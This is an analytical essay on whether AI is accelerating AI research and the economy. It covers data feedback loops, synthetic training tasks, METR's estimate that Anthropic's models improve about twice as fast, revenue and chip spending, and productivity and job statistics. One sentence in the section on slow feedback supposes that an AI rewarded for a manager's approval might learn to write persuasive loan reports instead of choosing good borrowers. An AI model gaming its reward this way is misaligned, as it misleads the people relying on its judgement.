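Nobody knows the value of *d*. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates even of how much AI companies spend on data, and they calibrate only the research loop. They also assume that 1% more output yields new data 1% faster, which is probably too optimistic when new customers ask for much the same things as existing ones.

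Output in this model can mean one AI company's revenue instead of national output. A company could therefore benefit from the data loop long before AI visibly affected the economy.

### The case for real work

The argument that AI needs real work to improve rests on the claim that a lack of data limits it more than algorithms do. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power. They expect companies to train AI first on records of professionals at work and then in detailed simulations of their jobs. After that, AI should be able to learn from its own successes and failures in deployment, as people do.

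In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of the progress that forecasters usually attribute to algorithms because computing power doesn't explain it. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that is far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though their designs are almost identical. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same computing power.

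*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. In the largest of these runs, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

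This supports Millidge's view, though small runs can't measure the design improvements that make much larger runs possible. Large models may also be less sensitive to bad data.

But the experiment provides little evidence that deployment improves AI. Most of the text collections were different selections from the same public web pages, and none of the gain depended on customers using AI. Much of the newer data that Millidge describes comes from experts whom AI companies pay to write questions and answers, or from simulated websites and computers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to the experiment by noting that automated researchers could test many such data improvements themselves. If he is right, a large role for data is compatible with the research-centred view.

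Tacit knowledge is a better reason to think deployment matters. A bookkeeper may know that one supplier's invoices always contain the same mistake, or that the owner wants to hear bad news by phone. Nobody writes such things down, and they differ from firm to firm. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, two researchers whose company builds agents that learn continually make a more general argument. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep learning from experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

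Cursor's experience supports part of this argument. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer, who may change an instruction partway through a task or give an unclear one.

### Manufacturing the experience

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that already sells simulated work environments to AI companies for training. Mechanize explains that a model gets a task, such as adding a feature to a program, and the grade for its work becomes the reward in training. Its founders therefore have a commercial interest in the view that AI lacks good environments. They also expect AI to learn from simulations before it learns from deployment, so even on their account AI could acquire many skills before customers use it for the work.

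AI can produce some of this training material. Mechanize says AI already partly automates the creation of its tasks. An article on DEV Community, a publishing site for programmers, reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In the main method, Cursor removes a feature from a working program, the model rebuilds it, and the program's thorough tests check the result. So Cursor found it worthwhile to create synthetic tasks on a very large scale even though it had plenty of live users.

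Automatic grading works especially well in mathematics, where a proof checker can grade unlimited attempts without any customer. It works less well where nobody can write a reliable test. Erdil and colleagues give the examples of judging whether code will be easy to maintain and whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want. AI-written tasks don't solve this, because somebody still has to decide what counts as good work.

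A company may also get enough experience from its own staff. Dong and colleagues trained their system on developers working at Tencent Cloud, and the improvement carried over to outside users. This matters most for AI research, which an AI company's employees do every day. They can supply much less experience of selling houses or running a hospital ward. Internal use could therefore help automate AI research long before it provided enough data for most other jobs.

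### Learning after release

Most AI systems don't change their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while people use them, but the systems can still store notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved corrections and the outcomes of earlier tasks in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed.

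Sustained learning is harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, detailed feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

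A system with a constant 76% chance of passing each level would pass 47% of levels and complete 25% of tasks, which is almost the same as the best system's result. Experience from earlier levels therefore didn't visibly make later ones easier, although the later levels may have been harder.

Updating a model's weights could store much more than notes can, but new training can overwrite old skills (catastrophic forgetting). *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes collecting experience from users and updating the model centrally, without human labels or simulations. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that training can improve how an agent uses its stored experience, so combining notes with training may work best.

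### Contracts, privacy and slow feedback

AI companies are often not allowed to use the most valuable records. A bank or law firm may insist on a contract that forbids training on its files, because a model trained on one client's secrets could reveal them to another. Privacy law can also let people demand that a company delete their data. Deleting a stored record is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is very hard because training spreads that influence across the model's weights.

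Notes kept within one customer's account avoid much of this problem, but other customers don't benefit from them. A thousand firms might each have to teach their AI systems the same lesson. Contracts may therefore do more to slow the spread of lessons between firms than to stop AI from learning a particular firm's work. Such contracts also weaken the explosive result of Farboodi and colleagues, which assumes that every producer can use everyone else's data.

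Slow feedback is harder to avoid. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit, and a five-hour training cycle allows up to about 1,750 updates a year. An AI system that approves business loans may not find out for years which borrowers default. A company could reward it for a manager's approval in the meantime, but the system might then learn to write persuasive reports instead of choosing good borrowers. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer programming jobs, but clearer because users will judge a finished result.

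AI learns fastest from live use in work such as programming, which is also among the easiest to simulate. In work that is hard to simulate well, real experience is more valuable but often takes much longer to collect.

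## Measuring the acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies' own staff use AI for programming and research more heavily than almost anyone else, so if AI is already speeding up AI research, the evidence should appear there first. The easiest evidence to collect is the amount of code staff write, followed by their own estimates of uplift, meaning how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Controlled trials are more reliable because they compare similar tasks done with and without AI. The most direct evidence is the pace at which the models improve, but factors other than AI can also change that pace.

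### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic four years of work only if it would otherwise have assigned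 someone to do them. Extra code can also pile up waiting for human review, which Anthropic reports has become a bottleneck.

### From code to progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes five hours. If the researcher keeps the same mix of coding and other work, output rises by 60%. If extra code can partly replace other work, output might double.

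Even then, research doesn't go twice as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is

(speed of human work)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, doubling each researcher's output therefore speeds up research by about 46%. AI also improves through larger training runs, and better algorithms don't increase their size. If algorithms account for half of all progress, the overall pace rises by only 23%, even when coding is four times as fast.

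Kwa used similar reasoning to work out what eight times as much code implies. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, output per researcher rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The answer hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.7 and 2.9 whether code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5) or a good one (an elasticity of 2). If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to yield 23 times as much as before. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and each hour yields about five times as much.

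| Change in code | Output per researcher | Speed of research | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2.0 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 times as much | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 times, but AI helps most with less important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| The same, if AI also needs 1.8 times as many lines | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

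The second column follows Kwa's model, and the other two apply Greenblatt's formula and the assumption that algorithms account for half of progress.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone have raised output per researcher about 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The true figure could be lower if staff write code that is fun to produce but contributes little to research, or higher because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the non-coding half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

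### Asking the staff

Self-reported uplift has risen quickly. In November 2025, wunan cited a survey on LessWrong in which heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

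Such answers are hard to trust because respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk from faster AI research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier studies had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

Taken at face value, a fourfold increase in output per researcher would make research about 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. The figure for overall progress is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

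### Trials with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason for distrusting self-reports. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use the AI tools of February to June 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

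That result describes tools that are now obsolete. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks the second experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect and probably understates the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. These are the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Other developers declined to take part at all, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once,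 so it was unclear how long each task had taken.

METR now believes that AI probably speeds developers up. But the two trials timed developers on open-source tasks and didn't measure whether AI helps researchers discover better ways to train models, which matters most for AI research.

### Testing Claude's research

Anthropic has also tested how well its models do parts of the research. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so these figures show the trend in ability, not how much faster real training runs would be.

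A more open-ended project tested whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

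Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. The improvement between models is informative, but the percentages don't show how the models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When researchers had made a strong choice, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

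### The September calibration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined estimates like these to ask whether AI research at the leading companies already sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

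They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They estimated the third quantity from the effect of training compute on the index, which rises by about 6.5 points whenever compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

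No study measures that quantity directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time there was no conclusive evidence of any uplift. If uplift then rose to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey, each point was worth

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9% more research effort, which is below the threshold.

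The average of 9% per point is probably too high, because a fourfold rise in output per researcher means a less than fourfold rise in research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, research effort rose by a factor of only 2.1, or about 5% per point. But recent points may add more than early ones, since models that can run experiments help researchers in ways that earlier chatbots could not.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress used. The table is again based on the assumption that research effort triples each year.

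| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would be 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The calibration is therefore mainly useful for identifying which numbers AI companies would need to publish.

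### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Two months later, METR published an estimate based on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

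The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

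The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 estimate is probably too high.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

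Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

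Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference matters because an AI-driven doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

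### One jump or continuing acceleration?

Publicly available models give less clear evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that on their own they could fit a steady trend with a single jump when Mythos arrived. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

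A single good discovery can produce a jump, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising the pace of progress. Epoch AI therefore fitted both trends with a single break and curves that keep getting steeper when it tested for acceleration in AI capabilities. One year of data from one company provides little evidence for telling the two patterns apart.

Some of the earlier acceleration also has a rival explanation. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, used to double every seven months and then began to grow much faster. *METR Time Horizons* attributes this to a rapid increase in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the budget and can't expand so quickly. A company could shift computing power towards reinforcement learning without using more in total.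 Anthropic gave METR data on each kind of training, but the redactions make it hard to judge how much such a shift contributed.

### What a doubled pace says about the feedback loop

METR's finding may seem to contradict the September calibration, but a feedback loop can double the pace of progress well before it reaches the threshold, as in Davidson and colleagues' growth model. If the loop has strength *G*, with 1 as the threshold, and outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing as before, the pace eventually rises by a factor of

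1 / (1 − *G*)

The table applies this to the calibration, with a threshold of 15% per index point.

| Extra research effort per point | Strength of the loop | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 times |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 9% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 15% | 1 | Keeps rising |

A doubled pace corresponds to a strength of 0.5, and the factor of 1.8 that METR attributes to AI corresponds to about 0.44. Even a tripled pace, the top of METR's plausible range, corresponds to only 0.67. So the two results are fairly consistent, and METR's report doesn't show that AI research at Anthropic sustains its own acceleration.

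This rough arithmetic may understate the strength of the loop. Progress approaches its eventual pace gradually, so a pace that has doubled within a year and is still rising suggests something stronger than 0.5. The loop also gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. The two results are not fully independent, since Cunningham and one other author of the calibration both work at METR, which also supported the paper.

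### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, followed the path from code to progress in reverse. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace and asks how much AI must be helping each researcher:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
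2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's guess for the uplift needed today is about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. The agreement offers limited reassurance because self-reports are unreliable and Cotra's figure depends heavily on squaring an uncertain estimate of how much faster algorithms are improving. If they are improving only 1.5 times as fast, the same method gives an uplift of a little over 2 times.

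The twelvefold uplift would not necessarily put Anthropic above the threshold either. By Greenblatt's formula, going from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift multiplies research effort by 1.8. If the models gained eight index points in that time (a hypothetical figure), each point would raise research effort by about 8%, which is more than the earlier average of 5% but only about half of the 15% required.

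### Shorter forecasts and the sceptics

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Mowshowitz says many people moved their forecasts earlier in response, and progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

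Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even more. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

METR's report is one of his reasons, and the companies' spending is another. During the summer, the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from each using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure shows how useful researchers find AI, but also that part of the speed comes from spending more. At $7,000 a day, a researcher uses about $1.75 million of AI in 250 working days, so such growth can't continue for long without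 much more revenue or investment.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with AI's recent success in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, which AI has hardly begun to provide. AI companies mostly want recipes that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and a persistent search through combinations of known ideas can find those. He cites an argument from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

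The analogy works best for improvements that a small experiment can confirm, but many of the biggest past gains appeared only at large scale. Patel's forecast doesn't assume that AI can already do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, and says he has long argued that AI's poor learning on the job limits its usefulness. If he is right about both the forecast and this limit, AI research will be automated while much ordinary work still isn't.

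Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made the opposite case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), before METR published its report. He draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues but concludes that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that research gets harder as it advances, with each further gain taking exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology.

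Naam's estimate implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually speed up progress by at most about 25%. METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is 80%. Even if the pace has risen to only 1.4 times what it was and AI caused four fifths of the increase, its contribution would be about 32%. Naam's figure now looks too low unless the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused much less of it than METR believes. His argument that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace holds up better, and Cotra's third step relies on the same effect.

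The next year could also test Erdil and Barnett's expectation that a shortage of experiments will stop the loop after a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency. If algorithms used to triple in efficiency each year and now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a tenfold gain takes eight to ten months. The test is imperfect because their argument concerns a fixed stock of chips and Anthropic keeps adding more. But if progress stayed at twice its old pace through 2027 without faster growth in computing power, the shortage would be much less severe than they expect.

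## Checking the wider economy for the effects of deployment

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers only one AI company. If the deployment-centred view is right, AI's largest effects should eventually appear in what ordinary firms produce and how many people they employ. Most of the figures people quote about AI in the economy don't measure output or employment.

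### Revenue, spending and use

Revenue can understate AI's value because price cuts lower revenue without making the work less useful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

AI companies' revenue can also exceed what AI adds to the economy. A firm's contribution to national output is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI and its sales stay the same. Its contribution falls by $1 million, which offsets the $1 million increase in the AI company's sales. If the law firm also lays off ten people, output per hour rises, but total output rises only if those people produce something elsewhere.

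Spending on data centres measures how much companies are risking on AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year, part of it for future leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Building a data centre adds to measured output even if the centre is never put to good use. Extra machines can also raise output per hour by giving each worker more equipment (capital deepening), so total factor productivity is a better guide to whether firms are producing more from the same labour and capital.

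Use is also a poor measure of output. Mantell and Stewart report that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. But an agent that fails five times before it succeeds uses more tokens to produce the same result than one that succeeds on its first try.

Even revenue per employee can be misleading. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than for any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. AI may have made their staff more productive, but much of the revenue goes to the companies that supply the chips.

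### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, and its quarterly growth rose from 17% to nearly 50%, according to 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.

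The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. More recent growth looks uneven. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

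OpenAI's finance chief says business customers and consumers now each bring in about half of its revenue. Business revenue doubled during the third quarter and consumer revenue grew by 20%, which implies that the business share was about 37% a quarter earlier. Consumers pay mostly through subscriptions, though advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Nearly 100 million of about 1.2 billion weekly users pay. The rest get something of value, but OpenAI earns only advertising revenue from them.

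Anthropic depends more on businesses. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter.

These breakdowns don't separate coding from other office work. You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused much of this year's growth, after they became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If so, growth may slow once most programmers use them, as OpenAI's growth slowed after the first rush to ChatGPT. Growth could also continue if better models become useful for other kinds of office work.

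Most of this coding is ordinary work under Barnett's definition, but companies record some software development as R&D, so part of the revenue should count as revenue from research. AI for science brings in much less. According to Sacra, Anthropic has not reported significant revenue from scientific research, even though it sells tools for biologists and runs its own life-sciences laboratory. Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI companies would earn more from automating office tasks than from assisting scientists, and they have been right so far.

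Anthropic itself plans for research to play a larger role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Ordinary work can therefore supply the revenue while the company expects its lead to come from research.

AI revenue is still small compared with the world economy. You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI brings in nearly $200 billion a year, which they put at around a thousandth of world output. If the leading companies kept tripling their revenue each year, that revenue would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but it shows that revenue growth must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

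### How companies divide their chips

Companies use computing power to develop models and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving a larger share to research and training in 2024. The table combines this estimate with Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's spending in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025, both of which rely on press reports.

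| Company and year | Research and training | Serving customers | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

OpenAI's research and training budget doubled, but its share of the total fell because spending on serving customers more than quadrupled. Serving customers did not leave research with fewer chips, and the revenue helped pay for more chips.

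Anthropic's split of computing spending between research and serving customers is harder to work out for 2026. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. In 2025, inference cost it about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers in the third quarter would have cost $10.2 billion, more than its total computing bill, so inference must have become cheaper relative to revenue. If inference cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have taken 69% of the computing budget, and at 20 cents it would have taken only 34%. The published totals therefore don't show whether most of the budget went to serving customers or to research.

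A large research share would not show that AI is doing the research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) explain that the budget covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models as well as final training runs. A company would need all of these even if people still came up with every idea. The better measure is how much computing power goes to AI agents working for the company's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list how R&D spending is divided between staff, data, experiments and such agents as one of the biggest unknowns.

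Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Some of the remaining chips run systems that select advertisements and recommend videos. These uses are ordinary deployment, though they attract little attention in debates about advanced AI.

### More code, but not much more software

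One would expect the clearest gains in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found coding agents throughout its sample of new projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and agents had built a large proportion of those projects almost entirely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts nearly two million public files on GitHub containing instructions for such agents. It also cautions that public activity doesn't show how much usable software people have produced, or whether agents caused the increase.

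According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

If the 180% figure is accurate, each release now involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may go into better or larger programs, which a count of releases would not measure, and some may go into projects that nobody finishes. The result also fits the weak-links argument, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

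The same numbers give some reason to doubt that faster coding speeds up AI research as much as Kwa estimated. Coding rose 180% while releases rose 30%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.25. Kwa assumed 0.5 when he estimated that eight times as much code at Anthropic would multiply output per researcher by about 2.8. With an elasticity of 0.25, the multiplier would be 1.7. But Anthropic's researchers don't have to find customers for every program they write, so a shortage of users should hold them back less than it does other developers.

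AI's effect on a project may also fade. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that monthly activity in open-source projects rose after they adopted AI and then declined. The share of changes that fixed bugs increased, mainly because the total number of changes fell. The study found no broad loss of quality.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms vary in industry and size, so the results reflect the whole economy better than a study of programmers can. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years.

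Executives may not notice a 1% effect among other changes in their business. METR's 2025 trial also showed that even people using AI can misjudge its effect on their own work. But if AI had already transformed most firms, so many of their leaders would probably not have missed it.

The survey came out in February 2026, so it can't reflect most of this year's progress. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years. The productivity gain would average about half a percentage point a year, which is useful but far from a tenfold acceleration.

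### Could national statistics show it yet?

Some economists think the gain is already visible. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. This is weak evidence about AI, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. For example, it jumped in 2020, when the pandemic closed many low-wage businesses and left a more productive mix of jobs. Growth in 2025 also looks less unusual compared with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average since 1987, which is 2.0%.

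A rough calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $22 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, or $87 billion at an annual rate. Suppose half of this increase came from American customers, and each of those dollars was accompanied by three dollars of additional American output. In an economy of about $30 trillion, this would add about 0.4 percentage points to a year's growth.

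An effect of that size matters, and is as large as Erdil and Barnett's estimate of the contribution from all explicit research. But statisticians could easily mistake it for ordinary variation, especially while data-centre construction is also pushing up output. So we can't yet tell from national productivity figures whether deployment has had a modest effect or almost none, though the figures do rule out explosive growth so far.

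### Fewer openings for young workers

The employment evidence is mixed. US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report estimates that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to about 1% of all US jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

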